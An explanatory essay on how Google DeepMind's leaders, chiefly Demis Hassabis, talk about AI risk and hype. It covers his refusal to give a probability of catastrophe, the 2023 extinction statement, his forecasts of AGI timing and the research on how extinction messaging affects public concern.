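# Google DeepMind leadership's case for measured, scientific talk about AI risk

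## The speakers, the company and the question

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It builds the Gemini models, which power Google's chatbot and the AI features of its search engine, and does scientific research, most famously on the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the original DeepMind in 2010, was chief executive until 5 August 2026. He is now the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

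Hassabis thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but he declines to say how likely one is. He recommends what he calls cautious optimism, which means going ahead with AI development while investing in safeguards. He wants more research into the dangers and new institutions to deal with them, including a US-led body, which he proposed in July 2026, to test the most capable models. Some of his colleagues talk in the same restrained way. Their reasons are open to dispute, because a scientist with no good evidence about the size of a danger ought to talk like this, but an executive whose company sells the technology quite possibly would too, to avoid frightening customers or regulators.

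### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Google DeepMind's is demanding because it requires an AI system to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A program that wrote better software than any engineer but could not learn an unfamiliar game as a child does would not qualify. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has instead defined AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

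The difference contributed to a public dispute in September 2026, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed the Financial Times. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, announced that the age of AGI had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an early proponent of the term AGI, thought this was premature and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. He kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, so at least one of the laboratory's leaders is willing to give a probability for when AGI will arrive.

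A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the group changes every few months. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, was a landmark in biology but is not a frontier model, because it does only one kind of task. Google builds Gemini to compete at the frontier.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or extinction. These outcomes are quite different, and a person can think one is much more likely than the others.

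P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, quotes two well-known estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a future that goes "really, really badly" at 25%. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because Hinton's has a deadline and a definite outcome, while Amodei's, as he phrased it, has neither.

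### The people

Hassabis, the main speaker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold and also runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on several interviews with him and describes him as more interested in scientific puzzles and in preventing AI from accidentally causing catastrophic harm than in consumer products.

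Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, can be blunter about safety than the word "measured" suggests. In September 2026 he said that the industry must not let capabilities get ahead of safeguards. According to 凤凰网, he also said it was worth considering Amodei's idea that companies slow the release of frontier models without halting research altogether.

Lila Ibrahim came from outside the field. She spent two decades at Intel, then worked in venture capital and education technology before becoming DeepMind's first chief operating officer in 2018 (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind's chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*). Earlier in 2026 she became chief AI readiness officer, responsible for helping the world prepare for AI. When a reporter asked her for the odds of extinction, she answered "It's not zero" and said anything further would be a guess.

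Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day. He has spent 13 years there, started its deep learning team, and led the work on WaveNet, a system that generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described him as an engineer few people outside the laboratory could name. His decisions matter more here than his public statements about danger. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, who answers to shareholders for the whole business.

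### From start-up to the engine of Google

Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI division, as Gizmodo noted in *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google bought the company in 2014. For the next nine years Alphabet had two large AI research groups, DeepMind and Google's in-house Google Brain.

In 2023 Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. The merger was meant to defend Google's position against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, and the new job gave him more influence over Google's AI strategy. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google had declared a "code red" because it feared losing its search business. Hassabis had previously led a research laboratory funded by Alphabet, but he was now also responsible for the models on which much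 of the company's commercial future depended, so anything he said about the dangers of AI was partly a comment on his own product.

Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes how Google's Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025 and drove OpenAI to declare its own code red. But by August 2026 Google had repeatedly missed its release dates for the next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Its best released model ranked below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and several others on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Well-known researchers had left for competitors, and some staff were in open dispute with management over military contracts.

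### The change of August 2026

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026. He and Pichai explained the decision to staff in a pair of messages, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and felt it was "close at hand". He thought it was critical to get the next steps right, and he was handing over daily operations to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what came next. He would also give more time to Isomorphic Labs. Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could focus fully on shaping the future of AGI.

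Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president. The laboratory has had no chief executive since.

Other accounts of the change are less grand. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that he had been passing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year, that nobody had forced him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. The Information, in *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, played down the news, saying Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory while Hassabis was its public face. Three DeepMind engineers were gloomier, telling Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind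 would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy.

These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests, since Hassabis could have tired of the job in the same year that his employer wanted somebody else to do it. Whatever his motives, he no longer speaks about AI risk as the head of the organisation that built Gemini. Since 5 August 2026 he has been a chair who advises on the models while another man oversees their development. He still holds two posts in the Alphabet group and leads one of its companies, so he is hardly an outsider.

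In his first message to staff, Hassabis's successor, Kavukcuoglu, wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that the laboratory must work with "absolute intention and velocity". Axios quoted the memo in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Responsibility and speed both recur in the company's statements on AI risk.

On 16 September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, led by Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from inside and outside Google. The institute's early essays cover AI safety, economic policy and what a good society with AGI might look like.

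### The extinction statement

The best evidence that Hassabis and his colleagues take catastrophe seriously is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In it, the signatories call for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

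The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. As the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains, they thought that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted each person who was worried to know how many others were. Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind, as did Legg and Ibrahim, who was then chief operating officer. Two of the laboratory's best-known scientists also signed: David Silver, a leading figure behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Ian Goodfellow, co-author of the standard textbook on deep learning. Manyika signed for Google and Alphabet. Suleyman, by then at another company, signed too, so all three founders of DeepMind put their names to a one-sentence public statement about human extinction.

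Signing the statement was more than a formality. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Hassabis, but noted that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed. The organisers also checked the signatures by email or personal contact.

The sentence commits its signatories to less than people often suppose, because it ranks a priority without giving a probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in two could sign it in good conscience, and so could someone who put it at one in a thousand, since even a small chance of losing everyone may deserve the attention that governments give to pandemics. The press release had a stronger headline, which placed the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the sentence makes no claim about the size of the risk. The signatories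 also did not promise to slow down, publish anything or accept inspection.

Neither Hassabis nor Ibrahim denies that AI might kill everyone. Hassabis never needed persuading, and he signed a statement acknowledging the possibility while running one of the companies that might bring it about. Ibrahim, who also signed, told Royle three years later that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", meaning risk to the survival of humanity. The question is why people who say this much go no further.

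### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Epistemic caution means saying no more than the evidence supports, whether the claim is about AI's harms or its benefits. Someone who won't guess at the odds of extinction but announces the date by which AI will have ended poverty is being cautious about only one kind of claim. In the same interview, Ibrahim was unwilling either to put a figure on doom or to endorse Elon Musk's prediction that money would not matter by 2036. She gave the same reason for both, which was that nobody can really predict what the future will look like.

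Reputational management means choosing words for their effect on the standing of the speaker or the company. An executive can do this without lying or being insincere, by choosing the true statements that do the least damage. Alphabet has clear incentives to do so. Its shares fell about 4% on the day that Hassabis changed jobs, though other senior scientists announced their departure at the same time, so the fall cannot all be attributed to him. Axios reported that one of them, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, said that outside a public company his team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was talking about research, but the same constraint applies to public statements on risk.

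Both explanations can be true at once, even of a single statement. A chief executive may sincerely think that no one knows the probability of catastrophe, and also know that if he said 10%, it would make headlines around the world, and legislators would quote it back to him in hearings, as lawyers perhaps would in court. He would then have both an honest and a commercial reason not to give a number, and he might not know which one moved him. The DeepMind Institute describes its output as "well-evidenced thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field". That phrase sets a scientific standard and also advertises the lab, and the combination is neither false nor odd.

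Quotations alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the two predict different behaviour only when the evidence supports one position and the company's interest favours another.

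## What counts as hype and what counts as alarm

Talk about AI is measured when its claims are no stronger than the evidence for them. Hype goes beyond the evidence about what AI can do or will bring, and alarm goes beyond the evidence about its dangers. Tone doesn't matter, so a dull press release can be hype, and a terrifying sentence is a warning rather than alarm if good evidence supports it.

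Scholars define hype in different ways. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the philosopher Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which suits boasts about existing products. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, counts an exaggeration of the positive side of science as hype only if it undermines the goals of science communication in a particular context, so calling something hype involves a value judgement. Telling an investor that a drug could work is different from telling a dying patient the same thing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a slower kind of hype, in which people promise to transform civilisation in a future so undefined that almost nobody can check the promise now. Hassabis's strongest statements are mostly of this kind, so the fair way to judge them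 is by the evidence he had when he made them.

### When a warning is justified

A person can be right to warn of a disaster that probably won't happen. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one of his examples, the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, argued for hours the day before the January 1986 launch that it was too cold to fly. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100. An engineer would be right to object to a launch with a 1 in 100 risk, even though it would probably go well.

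Price's rule applies to precautions, but it is easily misapplied to assertions. "AI might kill everyone, so governments should prepare" needs only enough evidence to show that the chance is not negligible. "AI will probably kill everyone" needs evidence that the chance is above one half, and the severity of the outcome is not evidence of its likelihood. By this test, the extinction statement that Hassabis signed in 2023 was a warning, because its signatories asked for the risk to be made a priority and gave no odds. The same distinction applies to benefits, since a small chance of curing cancer is an excellent reason to fund research but does not justify announcing a cure.

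A well-known objection to the rule is that anyone could use it to block anything by imagining a bad enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". His reply depends on some experts being willing to name a probability, and Hassabis is not one of them.

### Hassabis on other people's hype

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, Hassabis said that using AI responsibly in science meant being "extremely rigorous and careful with your tests and the claims made about the systems". He set this standard for himself and has often applied it to other people.

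In the spring of 2024, Hassabis complained that the money pouring into AI had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", as in cryptocurrency (Sloan, 2024, *Is AI the new crypto?*). Venture capital firms had put $42.5 billion into AI start-ups the year before, the Financial Times noted in the original interview. Hassabis objected that the excitement "clouds the science and the research". But he also thought that AI was in a way "not hyped enough", a remark Quartz also reported, and in the same interview he spoke of what might be "a new golden era of scientific discovery". So he did not object to people expecting a great deal of AI in the long run, only to what they were saying about it in 2024.

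OpenAI had described its model GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reports that Hassabis called this sort of talk "nonsense" in September 2025, at a conference run by the All-In podcast. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said the models could do some things at the level of a PhD, but a general intelligence would have to do so across the board, and the chatbots of the time could still get school mathematics or simple counting wrong if someone phrased the question in a certain way. He also applied this criticism to his own company's models. Talking to Manyika, he praised a Gemini model for its gold-medal performance on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and soon afterwards said that systems able to solve such problems could still fail at elementary mathematics.

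A month later, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, made a claim that outsiders could check, announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, describes what followed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Hassabis called it "embarrassing". The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. Bloom still thought the model's literature search was impressive, and said there was "no need to describe it as something it's not".

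Hassabis had good grounds for all these complaints when he made them. But OpenAI was Google's chief rival, and the start-ups were competing with Google for talent and attention, so an executive with no interest in scientific rigour might have said much the same.

Hassabis also separated himself from the pessimists in a Guardian interview in October 2023, and three years later he was still refusing to join either camp. According to 程's (2026) account of his October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he thinks people should stop treating AI as a choice between the end of the world and utopia. In a conversation at Stanford University in May 2026, he said that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and he suspected that the public had noticed ulterior motives, such as raising money (transcript in McDowell, 2026). He did not name these peers or say whether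 they were too gloomy or too cheerful.

### His own largest claims

Earlier in the same answer at Stanford, Hassabis had made a very large claim himself. He said he sometimes quantified AI's impact as ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two to get "a hundred X" and added that this was "probably an underestimate".

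The multiplication works only for the rate of change. Ten times as much change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year, but the total is still ten times as much. He also didn't say what he was measuring. Economic output, life expectancy and the number of people who have to find different work would each give a different figure. A generous listener would take "10x" to mean "enormous and very fast", but a figure of speech can hardly be an underestimate, and he later used it as a premise. He answered economists' requests for evidence with this forecast, saying he was astounded that they kept asking where AI was showing up in GDP when "it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution".

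In that conversation, Hassabis said "I'm sure of it" about whether AI would help with climate, energy and disease, but he saw "huge uncertainty" in how the whole thing would turn out. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes a similar habit in Dario Amodei and in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who present themselves as exempt from the criticism of AGI hype and then hype AGI themselves. Amodei, for example, opened an essay about how good things could get by writing that he was often put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets. The paper does not treat this as bad faith, and there is no need to assume it of Hassabis either.

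Hassabis closed Google's developer conference that same week by saying that people would one day look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". The word "singularity" usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that he had meant the period around the arrival of AGI, which he expected within a few years and thought would amount to "a new human era". He explained the timing of his remark by saying that agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, had become useful in people's work that year, and that several things he had thought were further off had come together. These developments suggest that the technology was advancing quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that AGI's arrival will change the human condition, which was the more striking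 half of the claim.

In January 2026, four months before the conference, he had said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the foothills may be a long way from the summit. But people who heard only one of the remarks would have come away with nearly the opposite impression from those who heard only the other.

Hassabis's remarks about space are the hardest to defend. In Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, from April 2025, he imagined people "traveling the stars" ten or more years from now, which he called the optimistic view. In a Wired interview published by early June, he said that AGI should bring an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and that it would begin in 2030. Burleigh (2025) put the date in the headline, *Top Google exec says AI will rival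 humans in just 5 years*. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, treated it as typical of technology executives who attach arbitrary timetables to science fiction. By February 2026 he had dropped the early date, telling Fortune (2026) that a golden era of discovery was 10 to 15 years off and that humanity would eventually explore the galaxy. At Stanford in May he said that travelling to the stars and using the resources of the solar system "really is going to happen" in the next 10, 20 or 30 years, if people get the technology right.

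In his defence, he may have meant that the era of flourishing would begin in 2030, with the spaceships to follow, and he usually attached a condition, such as building AGI responsibly. But the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away, and in none of these interviews did he explain how anyone would get there or what it would cost. His dates moved by years or decades within twelve months, and he mentioned no news about space travel that might explain the change. Catastrophe is also one way of failing to get the technology right, so by making his forecast conditional on success, he excluded that risk. These remarks are hype by the definition above, and they fall short of the standard he described to Manyika.

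### How far AlphaFold reaches

Hassabis can reply that he has already kept one extravagant promise. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment could take years. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 of them over several decades, and DeepMind used these to train AlphaFold. The system predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. The company put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute and included a confidence score for each part of each structure, so that biologists would know which parts to trust.

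Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold. At Stanford he gave the example of scientists working on neglected diseases in poor countries, who can now start with a protein's structure and go straight to looking for drugs. AlphaFold is about as good an example as one could ask for of AI greatly speeding up an important piece of science, and Hassabis told the Financial Times in 2024 that it was the best proof of concept.

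Hassabis's own account shows why other problems may be harder. He told Manyika that he looks for problems with an immense number of possible answers, enough data to learn from (or a simulator that can generate more), and a clear measure of success. Protein structure had all of these. Even so, AlphaFold 2 predicted static structures, although proteins move in living cells. AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs, but a living cell depends on cascades of interactions among many molecules. Hassabis has dreamed for more than twenty years of a simulated cell that scientists could experiment on, which he describes as still several steps away.

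After that, somebody has to find a drug and show that it is safe and works in people. Fortune's interview with him covered whether the first cancer drugs from Isomorphic Labs could enter clinical trials in 2026. A drug that enters a trial is still far from being a cure, and even further from ending all disease.

Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred a slower path, in which AGI came perhaps ten years later and researchers meanwhile built more specialised systems like AlphaFold to cure diseases. AlphaFold is good evidence that narrow AI can help science, and suggests that people could have some of the benefits without AGI. But it provides very little evidence about whether AGI would bring abundance.

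Hassabis seems to know that the industry is short of examples. "There should be 20 AlphaFolds", he told the Stanford audience, and he wanted his colleagues to stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and actually cure it. By October, according to 程, he was saying that curing serious diseases would be the most effective way to get ordinary people to accept AI. He may well be right about public opinion. But a cure for cancer would not be evidence that people can keep control of a machine more capable than themselves, so it would be a mistake to stop worrying about extinction because of a new drug.

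### "A little bit provocative"

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that, the week after the developer conference, Hassabis admitted he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative", "partly" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to feel more urgency about preparing for powerful AI. He said his economist friends were still not taking it seriously enough.

People can choose provocative words and still be measured, as long as they could defend the plain version of what they said. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker "you are killing yourself" has picked a blunt phrase to frighten him, and the phrase is accurate enough. Hassabis's plain version is roughly that AGI may be only a few years off, that its effects will be very large and that governments are not ready. That is a reasonable warning, and he gave some grounds for it. But "singularity" suggests much more than that to most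 people who know the word, and he explained his milder meaning days later to a different audience.

The setting also matters, because he said it on a stage where Google was presenting its products. A finance minister might have taken it as a reason to hurry, while a shareholder might have taken it as a reason to buy. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, said Google's press team might not have been thrilled by the line, which is slight evidence that it wasn't marketing.

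The harder problem is consistency. If the need for urgency justifies strong language about how near and how big AGI is, it is not clear why it wouldn't also justify giving a number for the chance of catastrophe. Hassabis could answer that a number would imply more precision than a metaphor does. That would be a fair defence of "foothills", but not of "10x", which is also a number.

It is also unclear whether provocation produces the urgency Hassabis wants. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI, so they have a practical interest in the answer. They did not test talk of a singularity,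 but Hassabis's phrase is at least as remote from daily life as the extinction messages they criticise.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A common argument for restraint is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and provoked Price to write his paper. Some critics add that such talk feeds hype and investment, because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the surge of investment, and the surge then made more people worry.

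Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

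The extinction headlines made people modestly more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

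In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the result may have been due to chance.

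Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", as the University of Zurich reported. The experiments remove one respectable reason for an executive to avoid talking about extinction, at least where ordinary readers are concerned. However, reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following years of news coverage, and governments do not divide their attention as individuals do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against the simple claim that such talk distracts individuals, but notes that it does not settle whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, research funding or regulators' attention.

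## Why Hassabis will not give a probability of catastrophe

Talk of extinction does not seem to distract ordinary readers from AI's other harms, so an executive needs another reason for refusing to give odds. Hassabis has explained his refusal at least twice. In *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI*, a February 2024 episode of the podcast Hard Fork, two technology journalists asked for his p(doom), or probability of catastrophe. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both pioneers of neural networks, disagreed about the danger. He took this to mean that nobody knew and that putting a probability on it was nonsense. He was sure only that the risk was not zero, which he thought was reason enough to study it long before AGI arrived. He hoped to have a better answer in five years.

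When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked the same question in July 2025, Hassabis gave a different main reason, which was that a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and found that sobering enough. He also said nobody knew what the technology would be able to do, how fast it would take off or how controllable it would be.

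The two interviews together give an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who states a probability claims a certain precision.
2. Nobody knows enough about AI's future abilities, speed and controllability to have that precision.
3. The best-informed people disagree, which confirms that nobody knows.
4. People do know enough to say that the risk is above zero and probably not negligible.

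So an honest speaker stops there.

Lila Ibrahim told Royle in August 2026 that "the engineer in me" kept her from guessing beyond "not zero". But engineers often estimate the odds of failure. Those Feynman surveyed after the Challenger disaster did, though they had the records of earlier rockets to go on. "Not zero" is also a very weak claim, since it is equally true of the chance that an asteroid ends civilisation next week. Hassabis makes a substantial claim only when he adds that the risk is "non-negligible".

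### Rough numbers

How precise a probability sounds depends on how the speaker states it. Somebody who put the risk at 11.3% would be pretending to know something that nobody knows. Few people would hear "about one in ten" that way, and somebody who says "between 1% and 30%" openly admits to not knowing much.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends rough numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unfamiliar process whose outcomes he has sorted into two groups, one of them secretly labelled "heads". The answer is 50% each time, although the knowledge behind it differs enormously. Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between possible outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask.

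He also thinks words are worse than numbers. A space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing by 2050 than for a 25% chance, yet "unlikely" covers both. "Non-negligible" covers a far wider range. When the outcome is everyone's death, it arguably includes a chance of one in ten thousand and certainly includes one in two. Two ministers could both agree with Hassabis that the risk is non-negligible while one prepared for a remote possibility and the other for an even chance.

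Alexander goes too far when he writes that somebody with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The number depends on how one counts the possibilities. If the only two are extinction and survival, each gets a half, but if survival with human control and survival without it count separately, extinction gets a third. Alexander adds, however, that nobody is that ignorant, because everyone knows, for instance, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

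Hassabis could reply that any honest range would be too wide to be worth giving. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires three things: AI systems capable of causing one, developers who lose control of them, and a failure to recover in time. Someone who could only place the probability of each, given the ones before it, between 10% and 90% would multiply them and get a range from 0.1% to about 73%. An insurer couldn't use that range, but a legislator would learn from it that the speaker cannot rule out a risk well above one half, which "non-negligible" does not convey.

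### What a number would rest on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a better case for refusing to give a probability than Hassabis has made himself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar cases, as car insurers do with drivers of the same age in the same city. Another is to calculate from a theory. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid strike, but scientists can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide.

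Forecasters have no similar cases and no theory from which to calculate the probability of extinction by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as precedents, but neither helps much in judging whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

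This is a strong argument, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Hassabis needs. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such numbers, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They do not object to academic forecasting, and they allow that forecasting may help companies. Hassabis was running a company at the time of both interviews, and he told Fridman that he had no number. Their argument would give him a good reason to keep a number out of a legislative hearing, but not for having none when he decided how much to spend on safeguards.

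Hassabis calls the risk "non-negligible". Like a numerical probability, that is a claim about the size of the risk with no table of past cases or proven theory behind it. He can answer that a lower bound needs less evidence than an estimate. Someone can be sure that a stranger is over 30 without being able to guess her age. Similarly, a believable route to disaster and no reliable means of blocking it might be enough to show that the risk is worth worrying about. That is a fair answer, but anyone who relies on a lower bound should be able to say roughly what it is.

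Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar difficulty. They think nobody can estimate the risk, yet they say that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Their disagreement is good evidence that the question is hard, but it doesn't make every answer meaningless. Someone who trusted the two men equally, and took Hinton's estimate as 15% and LeCun's as practically zero, would arrive at 7.5%, while someone who thought LeCun nine times as likely to be right would arrive at 1.5%. Neither figure deserves much confidence, but both are more informative than "non-zero".

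One objection is that averaging two guesses only produces another guess. A forecasting tournament in late 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, gives this some support. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spend months trying to persuade one another, and paid those who succeeded. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Hardly anyone changed their mind, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview well beyond AI.

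Hassabis is right that the disagreement is deep and that more discussion won't necessarily resolve it. But three quarters of the AI experts put the probability of catastrophe at 12% or below, and three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or below, so Hinton's estimate was high even among specialists.

Hassabis takes sides on other questions where experts disagree. In an interview published by CMSWire, he rejected LeCun's view that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a dead end. To him, the only debate was whether they would be a key component of AGI or the only one. He knows the field about as well as LeCun or Hinton, and is better placed than almost anyone to say whose arguments about risk are stronger. On Google DeepMind's own podcast, he said he was "in the middle" between the famous people who see no risk and those like Hinton who see a great deal, which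 is already a rough estimate, though without figures.

### Fifty per cent by 2030

Hassabis told Fridman that a p(doom) would imply false precision, but about an hour earlier he had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at "sort of 50%". He also thought it was "kind of 50/50" whether developers would need new inventions to reach AGI or could get there by scaling up existing methods. Both figures are clearly approximate. On these questions he seems to agree with Alexander that a round number is a convenient way to express an uncertain opinion.

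In January 2026, Hassabis said at Davos that he was still on about the same timeline. By May, in the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he expected AGI in maybe 2030, "plus or minus a year". This sounds bolder, because a 50% chance by 2030 means a 50% chance that AGI comes later or never, while "plus or minus a year" makes a later date or never much less likely, if he meant a range that would probably contain the answer.

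The date of AGI's arrival is arguably easier to forecast than a catastrophe. Hassabis and his co-founders planned DeepMind in 2010 as a roughly 20-year project, and he has watched its systems improve ever since. As chief executive, he saw models before the public did and knew how much computing power the company planned to buy. He could compare what the systems did each year with what the human brain does and look for what was missing. In July 2025, he said they lacked consistency across tasks and true invention.

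Forecasters of progress can also check their predictions against events along the way. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language that it had mostly learned for itself. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022, about three years after his deadline. A forecaster who learns that he was three years off can adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts of AI milestones more defensible for this reason.

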